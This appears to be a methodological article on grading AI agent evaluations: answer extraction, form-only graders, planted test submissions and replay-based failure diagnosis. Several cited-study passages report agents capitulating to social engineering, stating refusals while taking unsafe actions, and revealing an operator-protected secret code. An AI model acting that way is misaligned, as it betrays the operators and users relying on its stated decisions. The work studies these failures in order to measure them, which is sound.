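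Responses without an answer must still count in the score. Xiao and Cai found that the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, left out any question with no submitted answer. The program gave Gemma 4 31B a score of 58.0%, almost 6 points ahead of Luna, although 53 of Gemma's 285 answers were missing. When Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as wrong, Gemma's score fell to 47.2%, just below Luna's 47.9%.

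Finally, the evaluator should fix the extraction rules before comparing models, using trial outputs from all of them. When *Artificial Societies Benchmark* added rules based on the answer forms it had observed, it recovered 2,179 answers, 2,119 of them from Mistral. Without those rules, Mistral would have appeared to leave many more questions unanswered. An evaluator who adds rules only for a favored model can raise that model's score in the same way.

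If a parser bug is found later, the evaluator should fix it and rescore every model's stored outputs. *SEPAL* (2026), a study of collaboration between models, did this and also records the parser version in every results file. For *Steering Under Compression* (2026), reviewers checked all 1,644 answers whose score changed after a parser correction. They saw the reference answer beside the original text, which may have made them more willing to accept the new reading. It would have been better to hide the reference. If a language model extracts the answers, the evaluator should also save the extractor's output, because MedVision found that results vary between runs even with greedy decoding.

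### Measuring the extractor's errors

To check an extractor, people should read a sample of outputs without seeing the reference answers and record the decision in each, or "none" if there isn't one. Most of the sample should be malformed outputs, since almost any extractor can read well-formed ones. The sample must also include outputs with wrong decisions and outputs with no decision, because an extractor that solves the task itself instead of reading the agent's decision will still agree with the human readers whenever the agent was right.

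The table shows an invented check on 200 malformed refund decisions.

| Decision found by human readers | Extractor returns the right decision | Extractor returns a wrong decision | Extractor returns nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 114 | 0 | 6 | 120 |
| Wrong | 8 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 24 | 30 |

The extractor agrees with the readers on 178 outputs, or 89%, but its two error rates are very different. It misses 6 of the 120 right decisions, a false rejection rate of 5%, and gives credit to 14 of the 80 outputs that contain no right decision, a false credit rate of 17.5%. The measured accuracy of 64% is close to the true 60% because the false rejections offset some of the false credits.

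They would not cancel out for every model. Measured accuracy depends on both error rates:

```
measured = true × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true) × false credit
```

With these rates, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 87%, and one that is right 20% of the time would score 33%. The extractor would shrink a 70-point difference to 54 points, mostly by raising the weaker model's score. An evaluator can solve the formula for the true accuracy, but only if the error rates are the same for each model. The sample should include enough outputs from every model and format to check whether they are.

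Published checks often leave out part of this information. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports how well a search pattern and a language-model judge correlate with 1,200 human verdicts, but correlations don't show whether a method is too strict or too generous. *LogicSkills* reports extraction accuracy of 98% to 99% on 100 outputs that included right and wrong answers. But a person reviewed only the five outputs that an earlier check had flagged and ten of the others, so there may be undetected errors in the remaining 85. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a true error rate of about 3%, even if the extractor makes no errors on it.

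## Checking the decision inside well-formed output

A parser accepts a wrong decision if the output is in a valid format. An evaluator who tracks only the share of valid outputs will therefore see an improvement whenever malformed outputs become valid, even if most of the newly valid outputs contain wrong decisions and right decisions become rarer.

### More valid outputs, fewer right answers

Ray measured this effect in three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 generated problems in arithmetic, letter joining, object tracking, true-or-false logic and tool arguments. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field. The mask raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy, which counts right answers even in malformed outputs, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

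Ray's figures imply the following shares of all outputs:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Right and valid** | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| **Right but malformed** | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| **Wrong but valid** | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| **Wrong and malformed** | 30.8% | 0.0% |

The strict score (the first row) hardly changed, while the lenient score (the first two rows together) fell by almost half. Without the mask, four in five malformed outputs were also wrong, so a parser would have rejected many wrong answers by accident, whereas with the mask it would have accepted every wrong answer.

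The arithmetic problems are the clearest example. Validity rose from 33% to 100% and the strict score from 3.3% to 5.3%, but the lenient score fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Without the answer-only schema, the models may have written out their working around the JSON, which the schema prevented.

The mask affected the three models differently. Answer accuracy fell by 20 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 12 for the smaller Qwen model. SmolLM2 benefited because much of its JSON had been malformed without the mask. Its share of correct, valid outputs rose by about 16 points, although its share of wrong but valid outputs rose by 37. In a separate test, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

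These results come from synthetic problems, some of which were poor tests. Accuracy on letter joining and tool arguments was at or near zero in both conditions, so those problems could not reveal a loss. On true-or-false logic, the models scored 33.3% with the schema, which is worse than guessing.

### A 30-minute meeting booked for three hours

Ray also had the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turn 200 requests into calendar events, either with a prompt for JSON or with a mask that enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the mask.

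In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model wrote the right date, time, attendee and topic, but set `duration_minutes` to 180. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so a calendar program would have accepted the call and booked three hours.

All 104 wrong calls had a wrong duration, and only two had any other error, a wrong topic. Duration is the only numeric field in the schema, so this looks like a specific problem with writing that number, not a general decline in judgment. Counting errors by field is a quick way to find such a pattern.

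It is less clear that the mask caused the problem. All 200 outputs in the prompt-only condition already satisfied the schema, so a mask that removed only schema-breaking tokens should have changed very little. Something else probably differed between the conditions. The prompt printed in Ray's appendix names the tool but not its fields. Since the model still used the right field names in at least 91.5% of the prompt-only outputs, it presumably had further instructions. If the schema condition lacked these instructions, the model had to fill in the fields without a description of them. The decoding software may also have imposed rules beyond the schema, such as a fixed field order.

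Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem before applying the format. In the calendar task, this method also scored 91.5%, but only because a program repackaged the prompt-only outputs. A small test of four models on 100 problems each provides better evidence. When the models reasoned first and packaged the answer afterwards, 40.7% of outputs were both correct and valid, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema.

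### Valid but wrong outputs from larger models

Larger models may lose little accuracy when they have to follow a format, but still put wrong decisions in valid output. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, the study of restaurant-ordering agents, gpt-oss-120b wrote valid output every time. It got 83.0% of orders exactly right when the prompt asked for JSON and 81.3% with an enforced schema, a difference that was not significant. The other three models also wrote valid output every time with the schema, but got only 36.0%, 30.7% and 2.0% of orders right.

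When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, Qwen3-30B ordered avocado in both. When another customer ruled out dairy and then asked for cheese sauce, the model accepted the order. These errors differ in severity, and the exact-match rule also fails an order for omitting a default size. The study therefore separately counts orders an agent should never have accepted. With the schema, these made up 14.3% of Qwen's outputs and none of gpt-oss-120b's.

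*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found a similar gap between validity and correctness on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B always wrote valid calls without a mask, and adding one left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. This is expected when a mask has nothing to correct, and it is another reason to doubt that masking alone caused the calendar errors. For Qwen3-8B, the mask raised validity by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5, so the share of valid but wrong calls rose by 10 points.

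Verma also measured how often the models refrained from calling a tool when none was suitable. Qwen did so in 91.5% of cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in 46.0%. A test in which every task required a call would not have shown this difference between Llama and Mistral, whose accuracy was almost the same.

### Graders that check only the form

Some graders check more than syntax but still don't check whether the work is right. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an early check that passed a runbook (a document of operating instructions) that had all seven required headings but no text under them. Requiring text under each heading would catch that runbook, but not one with wrong instructions.

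Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a more serious case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). Its agents download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with metadata and a log. The grader's largest category was "correctness", but the grader never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It scored this category partly by comparing the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had reported.

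Zhang and colleagues gave the grader three submissions for a task with 2,345 records. The last column gives the F1 score, which is 1 when a submission contains exactly the true records and 0 when it contains none of them.

| Submission | Original grader | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct records** | 0.987 | 1 |
| **Invented records with consistent metadata** | 0.987 | 0 |
| **No records, with well-formed metadata** | 0.648 | 0 |

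On a smaller task, the score for correct records fell by 0.398 when the metadata contradicted them. The resulting score of about 0.58 was lower than the 0.645 for submitting no records.

The confound is "double" because the scaffold also retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models submitted identical data as a result, and all scored 0.987. Comparing the data with the true records would not have distinguished the models either, since the data was correct. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four had an average F1 of 1, GPT-4o had 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B had 0, although the original grader still gave Llama 0.523.

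The grader also produced a misleading research result. Zhang and colleagues predicted that faults that became more frequent during a task would harm agents more than faults that occurred at a constant rate with the same average. GPT-5's scores from the original grader supported the prediction by a small but significant margin, although the data GPT-5 submitted was equally correct in both conditions.

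A check for completeness can miss manipulation in the same way. *Evaluation Theater*, an ICML 2026 study, tested eight frontier models in a simulated security operation. The models changed their verdicts for legitimate reasons in 144 trials and gave in to social engineering (manipulation by another person) in 49. A check on whether the model had addressed the evidence gave all 193 outputs a perfect score and blocked none. Since it missed all 49 cases of manipulation, the result suggests that the check would catch fewer than about 6% of such cases.

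The study examines this failure with a "mirror-pair diagnostic". The name suggests pairs of cases that look alike in form but call for opposite decisions. An evaluator can write such a pair for the refund agent. Suppose the order record shows that the kettle arrived 90 days ago, and the agent has decided to deny the refund. In one case, the lookup tool then returns a corrected date of 12 days ago, so the agent should change its decision. In the other, the customer claims to be the shop's manager and demands approval, so the agent should still deny the refund.

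If the agent approved both refunds, filled in every required field and mentioned every piece of evidence, a completeness check would pass both. The evaluator should give credit only when the agent handles both cases correctly. An agent that always changes its decision, or never does, would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

*Evaluation Theater* also proposes a Cognitive Compliance Index, which uses signals from the content of the output that the completeness check ignores. Its AUROC is 0.934 (95% confidence interval 0.899 to 0.966), which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen legitimate change against a randomly chosen capitulation about 93% of the time. The completeness check gave both the same score, so it could do no better than chance. To use the index to block decisions, an evaluator would still have to choose a cutoff and measure its false alarms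 and misses on new cases.

### Checking values and the final state

To judge a single call, the grader should compare each value that matters with a reference answer. In the kettle example, those values are the order number, the decision and the amount. The evaluator has to decide which differences to ignore. Ray's calendar checker, for instance, ignores capitalization and doesn't grade the meeting's title, although the schema requires one.

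If the agent can change data or move money, the grader should also check the result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a failure in which a tool carries out a well-formed but forbidden action without returning an error. If the kettle arrived 90 days ago, past the refund deadline, the payment tool will still send 40 dollars when the agent calls it, and the log will look the same as for a legitimate refund.

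To catch this, the grader needs the state before the call, the call's arguments and the state afterwards. The earlier state contains the delivery date, which determines whether the refund was allowed. It also shows whether the refund existed before the run. The grader should also compare all the changes with the expected ones. If it looks only for the refund on order A17, it will pass an agent that also refunds order A18.

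The final state can also be correct when the agent has done nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that such an agent would pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because those tasks required no database change and no particular answer. For a refund that the agent should deny, the grader could require an explicit denial as well as an unchanged account.

The evaluator should also confirm that a correct answer is possible under the test's limits. One ComtradeBench task required the agent to submit 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens in total. The output limit was 6,000 tokens for some models and 12,000 for others, which capped their F1 scores at 0.26 and 0.46. The comparison with the true records was sound, but the low scores reflected the token limit more than the models' judgment.

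For some tasks, a program can only flag possible errors. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) found many of these flags in schema-valid outputs, especially when models extracted information or answered questions about compliance. It says people should review the flagged outputs, without knowing which system produced them, before anyone treats the flags as confirmed errors.

### Testing the grader with planted submissions

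The evaluator can test the grader with submissions whose correct verdict is known. Zhang and colleagues use five kinds: correct, empty, fabricated, full of duplicates, and correct but with contradictory metadata. To pass, the grader must score the correct submission higher than the empty, fabricated and duplicate-filled ones, by more than the smallest difference it can register. The submission with contradictory metadata tests how far the grader relies on the agent's own report.

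ComtradeBench's original grader failed this test. The τ-bench and BFCL graders rejected every planted error, including all the wrong calls planted for 400 BFCL tasks. The test takes little work when the grader is a program, because the evaluator can write the submissions without running an agent.

For the kettle that arrived twelve days ago, the evaluator could plant these submissions:

| Planted submission | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict would reveal |
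|---|---|---|
| **Refund of 40 dollars on order A17** | Pass | The grader rejects correct work |
| **The same refund, written as 40.00** | Pass | The grader compares text instead of amounts |
| **Valid denial** | Fail | The grader checks only the form |
| **Refund of 400 dollars** | Fail | The grader ignores the amount |
| **Refund of 40 dollars on order A18** | Fail | The grader ignores the order number |
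| **Message announcing the refund, but no call** | Fail | The grader trusts the agent's report |
| **Correct refund and a second refund on order A18** | Fail | The grader ignores side effects |

The set should include a correct call in each format that the tested models use. Verma's parser couldn't read the calls of one reasoning model, which wrote them in its own format. The parser counted these calls as decisions not to call a tool, so the model scored only 10.5% on accuracy but 97.5% on refraining from unsuitable calls, the highest rate of any model in the test. Verma left the model out of the comparison. In a safety test, the same error could make an agent that attempts harmful actions look cautious.

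If the grader is a language model, the evaluator should run each planted submission several times, because the verdict may vary. The set should also include wrong decisions with confident, detailed explanations, which might lead such a grader to mark them correct. Planted submissions can reveal only the errors the evaluator thought to include, so the evaluator should add any grader failure found later as a new test case.

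### Comparing the prose with the fields

Comparing the agent's prose with the fields of its call can help explain a wrong decision. *Evaluation Theater* found a pattern it calls "recognize-but-capitulate", in which models wrote in their structured output that they were suspicious and then changed their verdicts anyway. The refund agent might write "I can't verify that this customer is the manager" in a `reasoning` field and "approve" in the `decision` field. Both fields are valid, so the output would pass a schema check despite the contradiction.

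*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* reports that agents wrote refusals while taking unsafe actions. A grader that reads only the agent's message will count "I can't approve this refund" as a correct denial even when the accompanying tool call sends the money.

To make the comparison, a reader or an extractor should record the decision stated in the prose without seeing the call. A program can then compare it with the decision in the call. If the two disagree, the evaluator should keep the verdict on the call and look for the cause:

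- *The prose is right and the call is wrong.* The required format may have changed the decision, or the agent may have given in to pressure. The evaluator can run the case again in free text, and then in the original format without the message that applied the pressure. Each version needs several runs, because a single changed answer could be chance.
- *The prose is wrong and the call is right.* The agent may have reached the right decision by luck. Similar cases with different dates and amounts would test whether it can do so reliably.

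The decision can be wrong even when the prose and the call agree. An agent may misread the delivery date, explain its mistaken conclusion clearly, and write a call that matches it. Only checking the order record would reveal the error.

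## Finding out why an agent run failed

A failed run often contains several errors, some of which led to others, and the score is the same whichever error came first. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that one coding agent may fail through a small syntax error and another by deleting a branch of a code repository, though the risks are very different. They also read transcripts from the airline tasks of τ-Bench in which a simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

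An invented run of the refund agent shows how errors can build on each other. The right decision is again to approve the refund.

| Step | The agent's output | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order A17 | 40 dollars, delivered 12 days ago |
| 2 | Calls `decide_refund` with "approve" and the amount "40 dollars" | Error: invalid arguments |
| 3 | Makes the same call again | Error: invalid arguments |
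| 4 | Calls `decide_refund` with "deny" and the amount 0 | Accepted |

The last call is valid and wrong, so an evaluator who reads only that call will record a judgment failure. But the trouble began with a format failure at step 2, and the agent might never have denied the refund if that call had gone through. To find out, the evaluator can work through five steps:

1. Rule out faults in the environment.
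2. Check the grader's verdict against the transcript.
3. Find the first step that went wrong.
4. Decide whether the intended action at that step was readable and right.
5. Replay the run from that step with only the format corrected.

Quick checks come first, such as whether the payment system was down or the grader was wrong. In either case, there may be no agent error to look for.

### Ruling out environment faults

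Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners, which are language models that search transcripts for signs of a flawed benchmark. They gave the scanners a useful rule for recognizing environment faults, which is that a tool is working correctly when it rejects a malformed call. By this rule, the two errors in the refund run are not environment faults.

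The scanners were poor at applying the rule. The GPT-5.4 scanner found an estimated 74% of the real tool failures, but only 16% of its flags were correct. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner found 17%, and 12% of its flags were correct. Some false alarms came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. There, the GPT-5.4 scanner flagged missing software packages as faults, although installing them is part of the task. Anyone sorting failures therefore needs to know which obstacles the benchmark's designers intended. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, describes the task, the environment and what the agents were told before interpreting any transcripts.

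Results from other runs help too. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent incapable. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with success rates below 5% on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Some faults are easy to fix once found. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

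### Checking the grader against the transcript

A reader next works out from the transcript whether the user got what they asked for, and compares that with the official verdict. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for 496 runs on four tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts spent 89 hours on the review, about 11 minutes per run, and concluded that 92 of the verdicts (18.5%) were wrong.

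| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ²-Bench Retail** | Database state and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| **MCP-Atlas** | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| **BFCL v4** | Program that checks calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| **LiveMCPBench** | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Each rate comes from a single agent, based on Kimi K2.6 for τ²-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 for the other benchmarks. An agent that phrases its answers differently could trigger different grader errors. The experts settled their disagreements by discussion, but the number of disagreements isn't reported, so some of the 92 cases may be debatable.

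One case of grader error is hard to dispute. A customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the right state. It answered $708, the sum of her two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included reservations she had asked to cancel, and failed the run. (The paper lists this case under τ²-Bench Retail, although it concerns flights.) A table of error types would probably list this run as a wrong answer by the agent.

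An evaluation can also pass a bad run. In one case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without ever calling the return tool. The database didn't change, the grading criteria didn't explicitly require a return, and the agent passed. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench Retail, 8 failed a good run and 3 passed a bad one.

A grader can give the same error label to different kinds of failure, so finding the cause requires reading the run. In a set of 50 BFCL runs, the grader marked 25 as failed and labeled 20 of those "state mismatch". In some of the 20, the agent had left out a required action, but in others the state differed only in punctuation or in a field that didn't matter to the task.

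Graders based on language models can also change their verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole LiveMCPBench test 23 times with the same agent, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In each run, a language model wrote new criteria for every task and then judged the agent by them. The agent's behavior also varied, so the spread doesn't come from the grader alone. An evaluator can isolate the grader's share of the variation by having the grader score the same stored transcripts several times.

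### What corrected verdicts do to a score

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. A new scaffold accounted for 36 points of the increase and corrections to the grading for 17, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that maintains the leaderboard. The team marked eight tasks as correct by hand and removed another because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

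The grader accepted numbers within a range calculated from three manual runs of each task. When those runs gave identical results, the range excluded answers that differed only by tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the agent gave a valid answer that didn't match the grader's. These grading errors were less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%.

The corrections described in the account all concern tasks that the program had marked as failed, so they could only raise the score. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95.5% beside its automatic score of 77.8%, but gives only automatic scores for the other models. A fair comparison requires either using the 77.8% or correcting the other models' results in the same way.

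Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 τ-Bench airline tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. Agents are scored by pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. Without the flawed tasks, the average score for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

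These averages correspond to 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25. The agents had therefore almost never passed a flawed task five times in a row, and nearly all of the gain came from removing tasks they failed. This would be expected if the flawed tasks were impossible to pass reliably. But removing tasks that were merely hard would have had the same effect, and the researchers used low success rates as one sign of a flaw. They also checked every task by hand, and an independent review by Amazon had flagged 20 of the same 25, so the selection of hard tasks is unlikely to explain most of the result.

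### When the task doesn't specify the format

Some apparent format failures are really faults in the task. Anthropic describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where a task asked for a script without saying where to save it and the tests looked in one particular place. Mohl and colleagues provide a rubric for judging such cases:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **0** | The task states the answer format precisely |
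| **1** | The task states the format, with minor ambiguities |
| **2** | The format is unclear or missing |
| **3** | The ambiguity caused a functionally correct answer to fail |

On CORE-Bench, for example, one task was to identify the color of a line in a graph. The expected answer was "blue", and the grader rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching color. An evaluator who finds a case that scores 3 should correct the task or the grader and not count the run against the agent.

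Mohl and colleagues also had scanners apply the rubric. They measured the scanners' agreement with human graders using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Sonnet 4.6, but the graders could see the scanners' output while grading. On an earlier set of transcripts, which people graded without that output, agreement was only 0.19 and 0.14, even though the researchers had used that set to improve the scanners. The gap suggests that the scanners' output influenced the graders, though the comparison isn't exact because the two sets covered partly different benchmarks.

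Each scanner missed most of the problems, even by the graders' own verdicts. GPT-5.4 found an estimated 25% of the transcripts that people scored 2 or 3, and Sonnet 4.6 found 45%. Together they found 61%. A scanner can therefore help an evaluator find ambiguous tasks, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that there are none.

### Finding the first wrong step

After confirming that the agent failed, the evaluator needs to find where. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for analyzing long runs, gives its AI judge a good working rule, which is to choose the earliest step where the agent introduced the error despite having enough information to proceed correctly. Later steps that only repeat or amplify the error don't count. In the refund run, this is step 2, because the agent knew the price and had the schema.

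Comparing the failed run with a successful run of the same task helps explain the failure. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 pairs of runs in their work on *AgentFixer*, a set of diagnostic tools from IBM. The successful run in each pair used a different model from the failed one. In 12 pairs, an AI judge that saw both runs explained the failure better than one that saw only the failed run. In the other 14, the explanations were about equally good.

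One of these pairs involved a question about how many days were left on a music subscription. The judge that saw only the failed run reported that the part of the system responsible for the final answer hadn't provided a valid one, which sounds like a format failure. The judge that saw both runs found a judgment failure in an earlier part, which had rounded the number of days incorrectly.

AI judges can also appear better at diagnosing failed runs than they are. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for this task, cites an analysis of existing tests in which always naming the last step as the cause was correct 67% to 96% of the time. *ReplayRCA* counts a diagnosis only if acting on it makes the agent succeed. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score on this benchmark by 17.1 points.

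### Deciding whether the action was readable and right

The evaluator checks the format and the decision separately at the step in question, as for a single call. In the refund run, "40 dollars" breaks the schema but has only one plausible meaning, so step 2 is a format failure with a correct decision. Step 4 is a separate judgment failure, because an error message doesn't justify denying the customer a refund.

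Agents that operate websites often have no schema to violate. *DRIVE* (2026), a study of such agents, uses a question that can replace a schema check: could the agent have completed the task with the same plan but different clicks and keystrokes? If so, the error was in the interaction; otherwise, it was in the reasoning. Interaction errors include page interruptions and missing buttons, so the evaluator still has to separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the environment.

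A wrong output isn't a format failure just because the agent reached the right decision in its reasoning. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied models that received conflicting instructions and identified the stage where each failure began. In one example, the operator had told a model never to reveal a secret code. The model noted this in its reasoning but still included the code when a user asked for its instructions as pseudocode. Kariyappa and Suh call this a response realization failure, and they treat the reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its output, not as an infallible record.

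Mulian and colleagues report that parsing-related incidents account for nearly 38% of observed task failures in production agent systems, more than any other cause. They don't say how many failures they counted. The category covers malformed JSON, missing fields and failures to follow instructions, so, like many published error counts, it may include judgment failures.

Not every deviation from a format causes a failure. Mulian and colleagues applied their tools to three models on 24 tasks and reported detection rates of 64% to 88%, but many of the issues were harmless because the models corrected or adapted to them. An evaluator who found a format error in every failed run would still not know how many of those runs failed because of it.

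### Replaying the run with the format corrected

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. The evaluator has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Rerunning the whole task is a poor test because the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons (*Beyond Skill Evolution*, 2026). The evaluator should keep the earlier steps fixed and change only the step in question.

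For the refund run, the evaluator restores the conversation and the shop's database to the point just before step 2, replaces `"40 dollars"` with `40`, executes the call and lets the same agent continue. The correction must not supply a missing value or add an explanation. Canale and Soulis remove free text from the actions they insert so that the model making the diagnosis can't pass advice to the agent.

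The agent might also have succeeded on a second try without any correction. To account for this, Canale and Soulis also replay the agent's original action from the same point, which they call a paired placebo. They continue each version five times and subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the corrected version. Even among 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, 16 were too unstable to use, because the agent succeeded in more than a fifth of the replays with its original action.

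For a format correction, there are four possible patterns:

| With the corrected call | With the original call | What this shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usually passes** | **Usually fails** | The format error caused most of the failures from this point on | Whether a change at an earlier step would also have prevented them |
| **Usually fails** | **Usually fails** | Correcting this error is not enough | Whether the remaining cause is a wrong decision or another format error |
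| **Usually passes** | **Usually passes** | The agent usually recovers from the error | Why it didn't recover in the original run |
| **Usually fails** | **Usually passes** | The error message helped, perhaps by making the agent check its decision | Whether the agent would have checked without it |

Suppose the refund agent passes nearly every time with the corrected call and hardly ever with the original. Then the format error caused the denial at step 4, and a more tolerant parser would prevent most such failures. But denying a refund because a tool returned errors is still a judgment failure, and the agent might do the same when the payment system is down.

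Five continuations of each version can reveal only large effects. If the agent passes four times with the corrected call and once with the original, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The corrected call also stays in the conversation as an example, so it may teach the agent the right format and make later format errors rarer than in normal use.

If the malformed call was the last step of the run, the evaluator only has to execute the corrected call and grade the result, since the agent has nothing left to do.

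### Making sure the replay is faithful

A replay is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program replaced the agent, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored states matched the originals according to a checksum, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

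The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved and restored that position as well, every replay matched. Comparing copies restored from the same saved state would not have revealed the problem, because those copies had always agreed with each other. Neither would comparing final scores, which were the same in every case. An evaluator should therefore first replay some runs without any change and compare each step with the original. Before they intervene, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and check that every result is identical.

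This kind of exact match may not be possible for the agent's own text when the model runs on a provider's servers. In that case, the evaluator can compare success rates over many continuations.

The transcript also has to match the environment. If the evaluator edited step 2 in the transcript to show a successful refund but left the database unchanged, the agent could look up the order and find the refund unpaid. The evaluator would learn little about the original failure from the agent's reaction to that contradiction. Executing the corrected call from the restored state avoids the problem. This is easier for format failures than for most judgment failures, because a rejected call usually changes nothing in the environment.

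### Recording repairs during the run

An evaluator can collect some of this evidence without a replay if the scaffold lets agents correct rejected calls. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, gives the agent a limited chance to read the error message and try again. It records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair. If only the form of the call changes, the agent had a format problem and kept its decision. If the values change too, as they did at step 4 of the refund run, the agent made a new decision, which the evaluator has to judge separately.

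Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose replacing the single verdict with three: whether the agent used the tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether a check of the outcome confirms this. The agent that transferred the customer instead of returning two orders should fail on tool use and completion, even though it passed the database check. But an agent can fail on tool use by making a malformed call or by choosing the wrong tool, so the evaluator still needs to record format failures separately.

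In Tool-Veritas, programs check the facts, such as whether a record has changed. A language model judges only matters such as the quality of the agent's messages, and it can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. That rate is higher than in the audit, but the tasks and most of the models were different.

In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas failed a run that the experts would have passed. None of these errors affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, but six affected GPT-4o mini. Sonnet completed 66 of 70 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts, while GPT-4o mini completed 58 according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts. Grader errors therefore accounted for six of the eight tasks separating the two models on the benchmark.

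### How reliably people can sort failures

Even experienced readers disagree about why a run failed. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators experienced in debugging such systems read failed runs by teams of agents. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on the decisive step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues' manual review of the τ-Bench airline tasks agreed with Amazon's on 41 of 50 tasks (82%). Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with Kirgis and colleagues' review on 72% and 80% of tasks respectively, and both flagged more tasks than the human reviewers did.

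Using several AI judges doesn't always reveal why a run failed. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 and two of the three agreed on another 346, which left 384 for people to decide. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may share a bias toward choosing the last step, for example.

At least two people should therefore sort the same sample of runs independently, using written definitions. They need categories for environment faults, grader failures, format failures and judgment failures, and must be able to label one run as both a format failure and a judgment failure. They also need an "undetermined" category for when the evidence doesn't support a choice. Without it, they have to guess, and their guesses will look as certain as the other results. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also marked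 each label as confident or uncertain, which helps identify the runs that most need discussion or a replay.

Discussion can improve the definitions. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on how to classify 71.4% of an initial set of 21 cases. After they discussed the categories, agreement was 88.2%. An evaluator should measure agreement again on runs the readers haven't discussed and publish that figure, because agreement on familiar cases may partly reflect memory.

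The readers should record their own conclusions before seeing the official verdict, the model's name or an AI judge's output, because these can sway them, as probably happened in the study by Mohl and colleagues.

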